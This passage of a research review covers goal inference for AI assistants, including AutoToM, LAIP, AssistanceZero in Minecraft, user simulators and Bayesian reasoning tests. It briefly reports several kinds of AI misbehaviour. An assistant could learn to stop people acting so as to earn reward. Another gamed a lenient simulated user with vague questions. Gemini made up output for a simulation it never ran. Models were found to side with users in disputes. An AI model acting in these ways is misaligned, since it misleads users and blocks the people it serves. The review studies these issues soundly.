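| MuMA-ToM | Beliefs and goals of people interacting | 63.6% | 81.4% | 35 | 13,600 |
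| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs | 50.0% | 72.5% | 36 | 12,000 |
| Average | | 63.4% | 80.9% | 30 | 11,300 |

When the researchers specified the models by hand, the average was 82.7%, so automating this step lowered it by less than two percentage points. This is probably AutoToM's most important result, because the need to write a new model for every situation is a major reason explicit models have been limited to small worlds.

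AutoToM's results on goals are less impressive than its averages. It answered 62% of the MMToM-QA questions about goals correctly, and GPT-4o answered 32%. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The 30-point gain therefore came largely from avoiding a systematic mistake that GPT-4o made. AutoToM also introduced errors on ToMi's simplest questions, about where an object really was. It scored 93% on these, and GPT-4o scored 100%.

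The number of language model calls AutoToM makes depends on how much of the past it examines. In one MMToM-QA story, Mark takes 23 actions while looking for a salmon and is about to open the microwave. This last action is enough to show that he thinks the salmon might be there, so AutoToM can ignore the earlier ones. A version that always used every step needed 117 calls per question on this benchmark instead of 31, but was only one percentage point more accurate. On average across all five benchmarks, it was about three points less accurate.

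At roughly five calls per action, an assistant that examined every step of a thousand-action session would need about 5,000 calls, so it must select the relevant steps in long tasks. AutoToM works backwards from the latest step and stops when it is confident enough. It could therefore miss a decisive clue that the user gave early, such as a mention that the client has old software.

### Hypotheses and arithmetic

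AutoToM changes so many things at once that it is hard to tell which of them helps. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) separated some of the steps. In its system, LAIP, a language model proposes hypotheses about what someone prefers, then estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis, with a separate call for each one. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

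In the main task, a person walks between rooms to reach a Chinese, Mexican or Japanese restaurant. They pass the Chinese restaurant, go far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and return to the Chinese one. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most and Chinese food second. LAIP, using GPT-4o and 20 hypotheses, gave this explanation a probability of 48%. GPT-4o gave it 1% on its own and 12% when asked in a single prompt to carry out all of LAIP's steps. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, LAIP gave the same explanation 0.3%.

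The researchers then tried ten routes with seven language models and compared each method with a hand-written exact Bayesian model. LAIP's answers correlated significantly with the exact model's for all seven language models, at 0.94 for GPT-4o and at least 0.55 for the others. The unaided language models' answers showed no significant correlation, even when the models were told to think step by step.

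One variation kept the separate calls but had the language model do the final multiplication and division too. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 then performed much worse, but GPT-4o performed almost the same. A strong model may therefore not need a program to do its arithmetic. GPT-4o still benefited from considering each hypothesis separately, which any assistant could do without an explicit Bayesian engine.

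LAIP needs a separate call for each hypothesis at every action, so 20 hypotheses take 20 calls and a million would take a million. This is practical only if a short list of hypotheses is likely to include the person's real goal, because Bayes' rule can't give any probability to a goal that isn't on the list. If the network has a 5% chance of proposing the real goal each time it makes a suggestion, and the suggestions are independent, ten suggestions will miss it about 60% of the time. Real suggestions are unlikely to be independent, since a network that has missed an unusual goal once will probably miss it again.

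Most of the benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they include the right answer among the options. Gelpí and colleagues also tried a more open-ended task, in which Carol tries to learn the food tastes of Alice, played by Gemma 2, from four meals. Alice likes Thai and Indian food but chooses it only once. Her other three choices have different explanations, such as illness or a lack of options. GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses and, at each meal, six things Alice might do. LAIP gave the two true hypotheses a combined final probability of 0.37, compared with 0.05 for GPT-4o alone, which mostly concluded that Alice liked plain or comforting food.

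Alice's actual choice might not be any of the six predicted actions, so LAIP weights each prediction by how similar its text is to a description of her choice. This avoids a weakness of hand-written models, which can give an unexpected action zero probability under every goal. But descriptions with similar wording can be different evidence about what Alice wants. For example, "Alice ordered the soup because she was ill" and "Alice ordered the soup because she loves it" differ by only a few words.

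This example also shows a flaw in the method. LAIP applies Bayes' rule as if exactly one hypothesis were true, but Alice likes both Thai and Indian food. Hypotheses written in ordinary language often overlap. If a network generates "likes Thai food", "likes spicy food" and "likes trying new restaurants", evidence for one is often evidence for all three, yet their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Zhang and colleagues report a related problem in AutoToM, whose probability estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

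Gelpí and colleagues warn that the proposed hypotheses may also reflect stereotypes. An assistant that guessed people's goals from their names or accents could then apply Bayes' rule correctly to a prejudiced list of hypotheses.

### Programs and pupils

Another approach models people's routines instead of their goals. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes short programs that might be producing someone's behaviour, and the system, called ROTE, uses Bayesian inference to weigh them against what the person does. A program such as "collect the cups, then start the dishwasher" can predict a habit without planning, so it should take little compute to run. But it doesn't represent what the person wants. If the dishwasher is broken, the right way to help depends on whether the person wanted clean cups or an empty table, and the program might not distinguish the two.

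*Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Qiu et al., 2026) uses an explicit Bayesian model only during training. The researchers train a language model to imitate the Bayesian model's predictions, so that it learns to update its guesses about someone's preferences as evidence arrives. The trained network no longer needs dozens of calls per question. However, an engineer can no longer read the list of goals, the prior or the likelihoods, which removes much of the reason for building an explicit model. The training would still be useful if it made the network's confidence better calibrated.

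A compromise is to train only the part that estimates likelihoods. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) trains a small language model to do this, then uses it to steer the estimates of a much larger one while keeping the step-by-step Bayesian update. This addresses a weakness in the other hybrids, which mostly take their likelihoods from models not trained to estimate them.

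That weakness matters because a language model's likelihoods can be as wrong as a formula's. Liu and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4o overestimate how rational people are. Suppose two goals are equally likely at first, and people with one goal take the obvious step 80% of the time while people with the other take it 20% of the time, but the network estimates 95% and 5%. After one such step, the posterior probability of the first goal should be 0.80, but the hybrid's will be 0.95. With the payoffs from the kitchen example, an assistant should ask whenever its probability for the likelier goal is below 0.90, so the hybrid would go ahead when it should have asked.

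Any of the benchmarks above could miss this error. A multiple-choice test gives full marks whether a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.80 or 0.95, and a correlation can hide extreme probabilities like LaBToM's. In the later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM's confidence resembles people's. This is useful, although human observers also tend to assume too much rationality.

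### Whether the gains survive better models

Nearly all the large gains in this section are over language models from 2024 or earlier, and unaided models have improved quickly on similar tasks. In the CLIPS puzzles, GPT-4V's goal judgements correlated with people's at 0.10. On similar two-player puzzles in the LIRAS experiments, the correlation was 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for o3, slightly higher than for LIRAS itself. The studies used different participants, pictures and instructions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large change.

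Some evidence favors the hybrids. Zhang and colleagues report that the later version of AutoToM outperformed large reasoning models across its five benchmarks. LIRAS did much better than o3 on the food-truck and reusable-key tasks, even though it used a much weaker language model. The hybrids' advantage seems to last longest when a task has unfamiliar rules or requires keeping track of what someone could see. Both are common in office work, where every company has its own procedures and colleagues often know different things.

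None of these experiments used a model from 2026, either in the hybrid or as the baseline. A fair rerun would use the same current model for both and give each the same amount of computation. AutoToM used about 30 calls per question, and the published comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4o could have done with 30 attempts. The hybrid could also improve in a rerun, because a stronger model should write more accurate descriptions and propose better goals. Ying and colleagues tested o3 only as a baseline, not as the translator in LIRAS.

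Better models would not by themselves show that hybrids can handle open-ended goals. CLIPS considered at most 12 goals, NIPE three trophies, and LAIP 20 hypotheses. CLIPS and NIPE checked every goal on their lists, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this approach breaks down when there are many goals, plans and commands. They suggest using sequential Monte Carlo, with a language model proposing the commands worth considering. That would reduce the computation, but the system could then find the right interpretation only if the language model proposed it.

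## A trial with human users and a very large set of goals

AssistanceZero, presented by Laidlaw and colleagues in 2025, was tested on helping real people finish a task, unlike the hybrids. It helped 16 people build houses in a game based on Minecraft. The game allowed more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. AssistanceZero handles this many goals by never listing them.

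### Building without the plan

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person sees a house plan as a translucent blueprint. The assistant sees the grid and the person's actions but not the plan, and the two can't talk. Both can move, place blocks and break them. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each incorrect one.

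The plans came from houses that people had built freely for an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues used different houses for training and testing. Some kinds of help, such as digging out a foundation once the person has outlined it, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

Solving the game exactly would mean solving a POMDP with a hidden state for every possible house. The researchers first used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, to train the assistant with a simulated human partner. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and its partner's moves also affected the shared reward, so the clearest pattern in the data was that placing blocks lowered the reward.

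AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. This method simulates many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaZero knows the rules and who has won, but an assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will score. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

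| Output | What it estimates | How the search uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | How promising each of the assistant's actions is | To decide which actions to try |
| Value | Total future reward | To score the point where a simulation stops |
| Goal | Probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house | To estimate the reward for each action |
| Human action | Probability of each action the person might take next | To simulate the person |

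At each history $h$, the search tries the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, $\pi$ is the probability from the action output, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried an action, and $c$ is a constant set to 1. The second term favours actions with a high $\pi$ that the search has rarely tried. After 25 simulations, an untried action with $\pi = 0.2$ gets a bonus of 1, while an action with the same $\pi$ that the search has tried nine times gets 0.1.

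The search then samples an action for the person from the human-action output, computes the new grid and estimates the reward from the goal output. If the goal output gives stone a probability of 0.7 in some cell, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. To score the person's simulated action, the search first uses that action to update the goal probabilities, since people seldom place blocks they don't want.

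### Eleven thousand numbers in place of a posterior

The goal output is ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers. AssistanceZero learns to produce them from simulated games in which the true house is known. For each cell, training penalises the network by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct block. If stone is the correct block for a cell in 70% of games with a certain history, the average penalty is lowest when the network gives stone a probability of 0.7. The network therefore learns to approximate the posterior probability for each cell without applying Bayes' rule, and a perfectly trained network would output it exactly. The training houses serve as the prior, and the simulated person serves as the human model.

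These numbers leave out how the cells depend on each other. Suppose a wall of 20 blocks is equally likely to be all stone or all wood. The goal output gives each block a 0.5 chance of being stone, as it would if a separate coin toss decided each block. In that case, an all-stone wall would have a probability of about one in a million instead of one half.

This does little harm in the building game. Points add up cell by cell, so the expected reward of placing a block depends only on the probabilities for that cell. The network also recalculates all 11,000 numbers as the game goes on, so after the person places one stone block, it can raise the probability of stone in the other 19 cells. The knowledge that walls tend to match is in the network's weights, where an engineer can't easily read it.

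Treating choices as independent causes larger errors in other tasks. Suppose two parts of a program must use the same file format, and the user is equally likely to want either of two formats. Writing both parts in the first format has a 50% chance of being right, but multiplying the separate probabilities for each part gives 25%.

AssistanceZero is still explicit in that it has a defined goal variable, a prior and a human model, and an engineer can inspect its prediction for each cell. But it doesn't contain a separate likelihood for each goal, so the engineer can't trace a wrong prediction to a particular assumption, as they could in the kitchen example.

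The finished assistant may not need its goal output. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and used only the action output, performance stayed the same. The explicit goal was useful mainly for training a network that could then act without it. This means the assistant takes little compute to run, but it also weakens the case for an explicit model as something people can inspect, because the displayed goal probabilities may not determine the assistant's actions.

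### Results with a simulated partner

The researchers tested each assistant on 1,000 games with unseen houses, using a simulated person trained to imitate human players. In the table, only placing and breaking blocks count as actions.

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Person's actions | Share of house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 71% |
| Standard PPO | 0% | 203 | 72% |
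| Best version of PPO | 7% | 191 | 74% |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 | 80% |

The best version of PPO received extra guidance on choosing blocks and rewards only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant this way could be dangerous, because it might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could earn the rewards itself. Also training PPO to predict the house didn't improve on this version, so AssistanceZero's advantage seems to come from planning with its predictions, not just from making them. AssistanceZero also needed a memory of the game and built nothing useful without one.

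AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to play close to optimally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* presents algorithms for repeated games that are guaranteed, over time, to achieve at least about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. But the algorithms' running time grows with the number of states, so they would be impractical for $10^{400}$ possible houses.

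### Which simulated people resemble real ones

Training AssistanceZero took about eight million steps of play, or roughly 5,500 full-length games. People couldn't easily play that many, so the method depends on a good human model. To build one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. Each person had a known blueprint, so the recordings show how people behave given a goal, information that Centaur's training data lacks.

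The researchers compared eight human models of three kinds. Reward-based models learned to build houses efficiently, and one of them, trained with PPO, approximated Boltzmann rationality. Imitation models learned to predict the recorded actions. piKL models used tree search to find rewarding actions, but favoured those to which the imitation model gave a high probability. The table shows the best imitation and piKL models. Cross-entropy, the kind of score reported for Centaur, is measured here on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

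| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models predicted people very badly. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, and choosing uniformly among 20,000 would give a cross-entropy of 9.9, which is better than the PPO model's score. A standard approximation can therefore be far from real behaviour, even in a task with a clear goal, though a Boltzmann model with more randomness might have predicted people better.

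The imitation model gave people's actual actions a typical probability of 0.15, but it built too slowly. Small errors led it into situations unlike those in the recordings, where it made further errors. Namazova and colleagues found the same weakness when Centaur continued from its own choices. Adding search brought the building speed close to that of real people with only a small loss in predictive accuracy. The researchers had tuned the balance between reward and imitation, so the close match in speed partly results from that tuning.

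They then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants and the reward-based models the worst. So a realistic human model improved the predictions and might also improve the help people receive.

### Sixteen people and four conditions

In the user study, each of the 16 participants built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant trained by imitation, and once with an experienced human player who couldn't see the plan. The order varied to balance out the effect of practice, and participants didn't know which assistant they had.

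The imitation-trained assistant was built in two steps meant to resemble the early stages of training a language model. As a counterpart to pretraining, Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a network to predict the moves in 10,000 simulated games without seeing the plans. They then fine-tuned it on the recordings of the expert assistant, after trying 540 combinations of settings.

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, with a 90% confidence interval of ±0.4. The imitation-trained assistant scored 1.7 (±0.3) and the human expert 4.0 (±0.5), so AssistanceZero closed about 60% of the gap between them. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were especially impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke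 the rest.

This result counters the serious objection that explicit models can't handle a huge set of goals or help real people. A network can learn a useful approximation to the posterior even when there are far too many goals to list. But several features of the game made helping easier than it would be in open-ended work.

The problem was easier than the number $10^{400}$ suggests. Most of those arrangements would look like random heaps of blocks, but the plans were all houses from the same collection. AssistanceZero could learn from the training houses that walls are usually continuous and roofs go on top. No similar collection covers everything a person might ask a frontier assistant to do. The plans were also assigned in advance and stayed fixed, so the trial did not include users whose goals changed partway through.

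The game could also count success block by block, whereas a report or a piece of advice has no such score. The human model came from only five people. The resulting assistant did help the study's participants, which is encouraging, but building a house to a blueprint leaves less room for individual differences than writing or managing a project.

The comparison with current methods is also incomplete. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine games with an expert assistant, and the study had no full RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF normally treats the assistant as acting alone, and that people would find it hard to compare single moves, such as one step left and one step up. These are fair reasons for leaving RLHF out, but the study therefore can't show whether an assistance game produces better assistants than RLHF.

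### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. The hidden goal would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real conversations, would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

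They expect training over whole conversations to encourage clarifying questions, which they think RLHF discourages. It should also reduce the incentive to deceive, because fooling the simulated user wouldn't help if the judge knew the real task. In coding, the goal could be a set of tests, and hiding some of them from the user would reward an assistant for finding bugs the user hadn't noticed.

The company Gensyn released two early demonstrations, which it no longer actively maintains. *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup. *Introducing CodeAssist* describes a coding assistant in which a fixed language model writes the code and a small model learns when and how to help from the lines a user keeps or deletes. That announcement contains no evaluation results.

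Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test of the general idea in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They took users' intents from real conversations and gave them to a simulated user and two judges, but not to the assistant. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, to satisfy the judges over conversations of up to five turns. This is close to the proposed recipe, except that the assistant didn't output an explicit goal or use tree search.

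The two main kinds of simulated user were a language model instructed to play a user and the same model fine-tuned on what real users had written. In a study, 283 people compared two assistants' responses during a writing task. The assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance, while the one trained with the fine-tuned model won 58% of the time.

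In simulation, the assistant trained with a role-playing user raised its score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that same user. But the role-playing user was too cooperative and predictable, so the assistant learned habits that didn't help real people. In a separate benchmark, a larger fine-tuned model brought a significant improvement, but a larger role-playing model did not. As in Minecraft, data from real people mattered more than a capable imitation of an ideal user.

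*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a similar failure. Its simulated user revealed the next part of the hidden goal when asked vague questions, such as whether there was anything else to add, so the assistant learned to ask such questions repeatedly. The researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the explicit list of goals but lets it grow, shrink and change during a conversation. A language model proposes goals in ordinary words, compares them in pairs, and uses the wins and losses to estimate how plausible each one is. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the hard part was generating good candidates. The method always chose the right answer when given 20 candidates that included it. When the language model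 had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as asking a model directly without a goal list (37%).

CLIPS couldn't ask questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that can. It keeps a few weighted guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when given examples of other users. A language model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

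REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could easily correct mistakes afterwards. But it plans only one question ahead, and it weights each guess by a language model's rating of how well the guess fits the conversation, rather than by a likelihood from a tested model of humans. Both REVOIR and the system by Ma and colleagues helped only simulated users, so the results from Suh and colleagues are a reason for caution.

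Some researchers prefer not to infer goals at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text or program and leave the important choices to the person. This avoids the problem of a missing goal, but an assistant that never infers the goal can't make the choices a busy user would like to delegate.

### Helping people in homes and with robots

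*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) tested a household assistant with both human and simulated players. A neural network proposes goals, and an inverse planner predicts what the person would do next under each. The assistant rejects a goal if the person's next action doesn't fit the prediction. It then looks for an action that would help with many of the remaining goals. If those goals all require plates but involve different tables, it hands the person the plates. The system outperformed every alternative in the study, although its tasks came from just five general types, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge.

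In the trial closest to open-ended goals, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*) had 12 people use a robot arm for a variety of tabletop tasks. A language model repeatedly generates possible goals based on the scene and what has already happened, such as putting food in an oven the person has just opened. The system then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of goals that fit the person's control movements, and the robot helps with the most probable goal while the person keeps some control.

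People spent less time steering the arm and were more satisfied with this method than with other ways of sharing control. The language model can still fail to suggest what the person wants. If the person's movements fit none of the suggested goals, the robot gives them back full control. This is a sensible way to handle an incomplete list, but like the method of Bobu and colleagues, it fails when the movements happen to fit a listed goal that the person doesn't want.

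## Tests of language models that have no explicit Bayesian component

Most of the systems described so far add something to a neural network, such as a goal list, a Bayesian update or a search. The alternative is to give a frontier language model the conversation and have it infer what the person wants. If it does this well enough, the added components are unnecessary. Researchers have tested unaided language models on tasks that range from textbook probability problems to conversations in which the user keeps changing the request.

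### Updating beliefs on evidence

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared language models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In one of their tasks, ProteinWorld, a model has to identify an unknown protein from laboratory measurements. The proteins are fictional, so the model can't rely on memory. The prompt gives the prior probability of each of eight proteins and the distribution of each protein's properties, and describes how the result of each of six experiments depends on those properties. The model has to state a new probability for each protein as results come in.

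In a smaller example with four proteins, an experiment returns −1.47. The values for a protein called Xylocorein centre on −0.78 and those for Nebulase on 0.94, while the other two proteins almost never produce a value near −1.47. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives Xylocorein a probability of 0.967 and Nebulase 0.033. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer at once, and exactly the right figures when it could reason first. With the payoffs from the kitchen example, an assistant that was only 0.643 sure would ask a question, although the evidence already justified acting.

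Without reasoning, all five open models in the study ended up giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal reasoner did. With reasoning, the newer models computed the posterior almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal reasoner. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers that hit the length limit before the last step. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

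A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the likelihoods. The standard way to estimate them is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random examples of each protein and averages how well they fit the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, identified this method without a hint. But when it couldn't run code, it described a simulation it hadn't run and made up the output. The table shows its answers in one case.

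| Protein | Reference answer | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it reasoned from each protein's average properties and ruled out two proteins whose correct combined probability was 0.42. Later evidence couldn't have raised their probabilities above zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. Filbry and colleagues attribute the small remaining differences to random sampling.

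These results undermine the argument that a separate Bayesian engine is needed because language models can't do the calculation. But ProteinWorld supplies a complete list of hypotheses, a prior, and the correct probability of each observation under each hypothesis, and the builder of an intent model has none of these. For example, nobody knows how likely a person who wants a formal report is to write "make it punchier". A language model that can write its own simulation could perhaps also write a small inverse planner when a task needs one, which would make the choice between the two approaches less stark, but it would still need a model of how people behave.

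### When the model supplies the probabilities

The other task, a version of the game 20 Questions, is closer to the situation of an assistant. The language model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, without being given a list of animals or any probabilities. After each answer, the researchers had the model suggest animals and rate how well each one fitted all the answers so far. They also asked it separately how likely each answer would be for each animal, and used Bayes' rule to combine those probabilities.

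Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a yes answer for an otter on each of two questions, "Does it live in water?" and "Does it have fur?" If both answers were yes, the otter's fit should be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so a rating of 0.4 would be inconsistent. Without reasoning, the models' ratings soon became badly inconsistent. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This tests only consistency, so a model that wrongly rated otters as likely to lay eggs could still pass.

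Filbry and colleagues then asked whether strict Bayesian programs still help. *BED-LLM* (2025) had reported substantial gains from such a program. The program uses the language model only to suggest animals and questions and to estimate how likely a yes would be for one animal and one question at a time. It gives equal weight to the animals that are still possible and chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty. If ten equally likely animals remain, a question that splits them five and five has an expected gain of one bit, while a question that is true of only one of them has an expected gain of 0.47 bits.

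Filbry and colleagues ran this program with three recent open models and compared it with a single prompt that had the model do the whole task. The single prompt performed as well as the program, and sometimes better. They conclude that such programs may no longer be necessary for models that can reason.

The prompt, however, told the model to list up to ten possible animals, propose up to ten questions and calculate the expected information gain of each. The model therefore still had explicit hypotheses, but they were in its own reasoning, where nothing enforced them. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond animals, whose features are mostly well known. An assistant that has to decide what to ask must both choose which evidence to gather and draw inferences from it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that reasoning made models much better at drawing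 inferences but only slightly better at choosing evidence.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting a language model to take evidence into account and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow rules of thumb the model had learned. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities are misspecified.

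The earlier example of an overconfident network, which estimated likelihoods of 95% and 5% when the true ones were 80% and 20%, shows how this can happen. If the person takes the obvious step twice, the correct posterior for the first goal is 0.94. Exact Bayesian updating with the network's estimates gives 0.997. Moving the log odds only half as far, as a more cautious updater would, gives 0.95, which is almost right. In hybrids such as AutoToM, a more exact calculation can therefore make the answers worse.

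In earlier research, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also traced most departures from Bayes' rule to poor priors rather than poor updating, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable pretrained models followed the rule more consistently.

A movie-rating test in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how well models infer what a person wants. It gave language models up to 50 ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then asked them to infer the type and predict how the user would rate another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but didn't reliably make better predictions. Asking a model to assume its own best guess about the type sometimes improved its predictions, which is modest evidence that writing down an inferred preference before acting on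 it is useful.

Samanta and colleagues also found that when models discussed a personal dispute with the person who had posted about it, they favoured that person more than when they only read the same facts. The seven models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than current assistants. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning would fix some of the errors in arithmetic, but it wouldn't necessarily fix a bias toward the user.

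### Stories about other people's minds

To infer someone's goal, an assistant often has to know what they have seen and believe. Theory-of-mind benchmarks test whether a model can work this out, using short stories and questions that are usually multiple choice. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning helps as much on these benchmarks as it does on problems involving probabilities.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four models that answered directly. The reasoning models did better in every pairing on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and worse in every pairing on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which includes nested beliefs up to four levels deep. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on HiToM fell from 84% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69% at its highest.

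The setup might explain part of this. Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens where they could, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. On HiToM, the wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cluster at that length, so some of them may be unfinished rather than badly reasoned. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%. They see this as evidence that long reasoning hurts performance, but the score would also rise if the model had been reaching the token limit before it could answer.

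DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better on HiToM when the researchers removed the answer options, apparently because the models had been matching the story to an option instead of working through it. This weakness should matter less for an assistant, because people rarely list possible interpretations when they make a request.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They changed familiar tests slightly so that the right answer was different, and gave them to several models, including a Claude model with its reasoning on and off. The Claude model averaged 0.71 on the 14 modified questions with reasoning and 0.50 without. In one modified story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then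 corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

Nearly every model failed on two kinds of changed story. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude treated this as a classic false-belief test and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But a flower on top of a chest is in plain view, so Adu would notice it was gone. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, without giving them a new way to understand minds. An assistant with this weakness might mistake an unusual request for a common one that resembles it.

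High scores on many of these benchmarks may overstate how well a model understands minds. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* that the benchmarks mainly test whether a model can keep track of events. In their system, a language model translates a story into a starting situation and a list of actions in PDDL, the planning language that SIPS uses. A simple program then carries out the valid actions and records where things are, who has seen them and who has heard what. The language model uses this record to answer the question.

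The table shows the results for questions about beliefs and goals in MMToM-QA, the benchmark about people searching their homes. The unaided models could also reason step by step.

| Model | Beliefs, unaided | Beliefs, with record | Goals, unaided | Goals, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 71% | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 91% | 44% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 52% | 89% |

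On goals, the unaided models did about as well as guessing between two options. With the record, GPT-4o averaged 88% across the whole benchmark, compared with 83% for the later version of AutoToM and 82.5% for people. It used three model calls per question and no Bayesian update. Some of the gains hybrids have shown over unaided models may therefore come from organising the story rather than from Bayes' rule.

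In the LIRAS experiments, by contrast, Gemini still did badly when given a symbolic description of the scene but no Bayesian engine. LIRAS had to match people's graded judgements, while the system of Yi and colleagues only had to choose an answer. A record of events may be enough to pick the most likely goal but not to estimate how likely it is.

The record also depended on seven actions that the researchers had defined by hand. When GPT-4o wrote these definitions itself, its score on MMToM-QA fell from 88% to 75%. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 errors made by the full system and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning about minds. In one story, Karen opens the microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips. An inverse planner would be unlikely to make this mistake, since someone who wanted the chips would probably have taken them.

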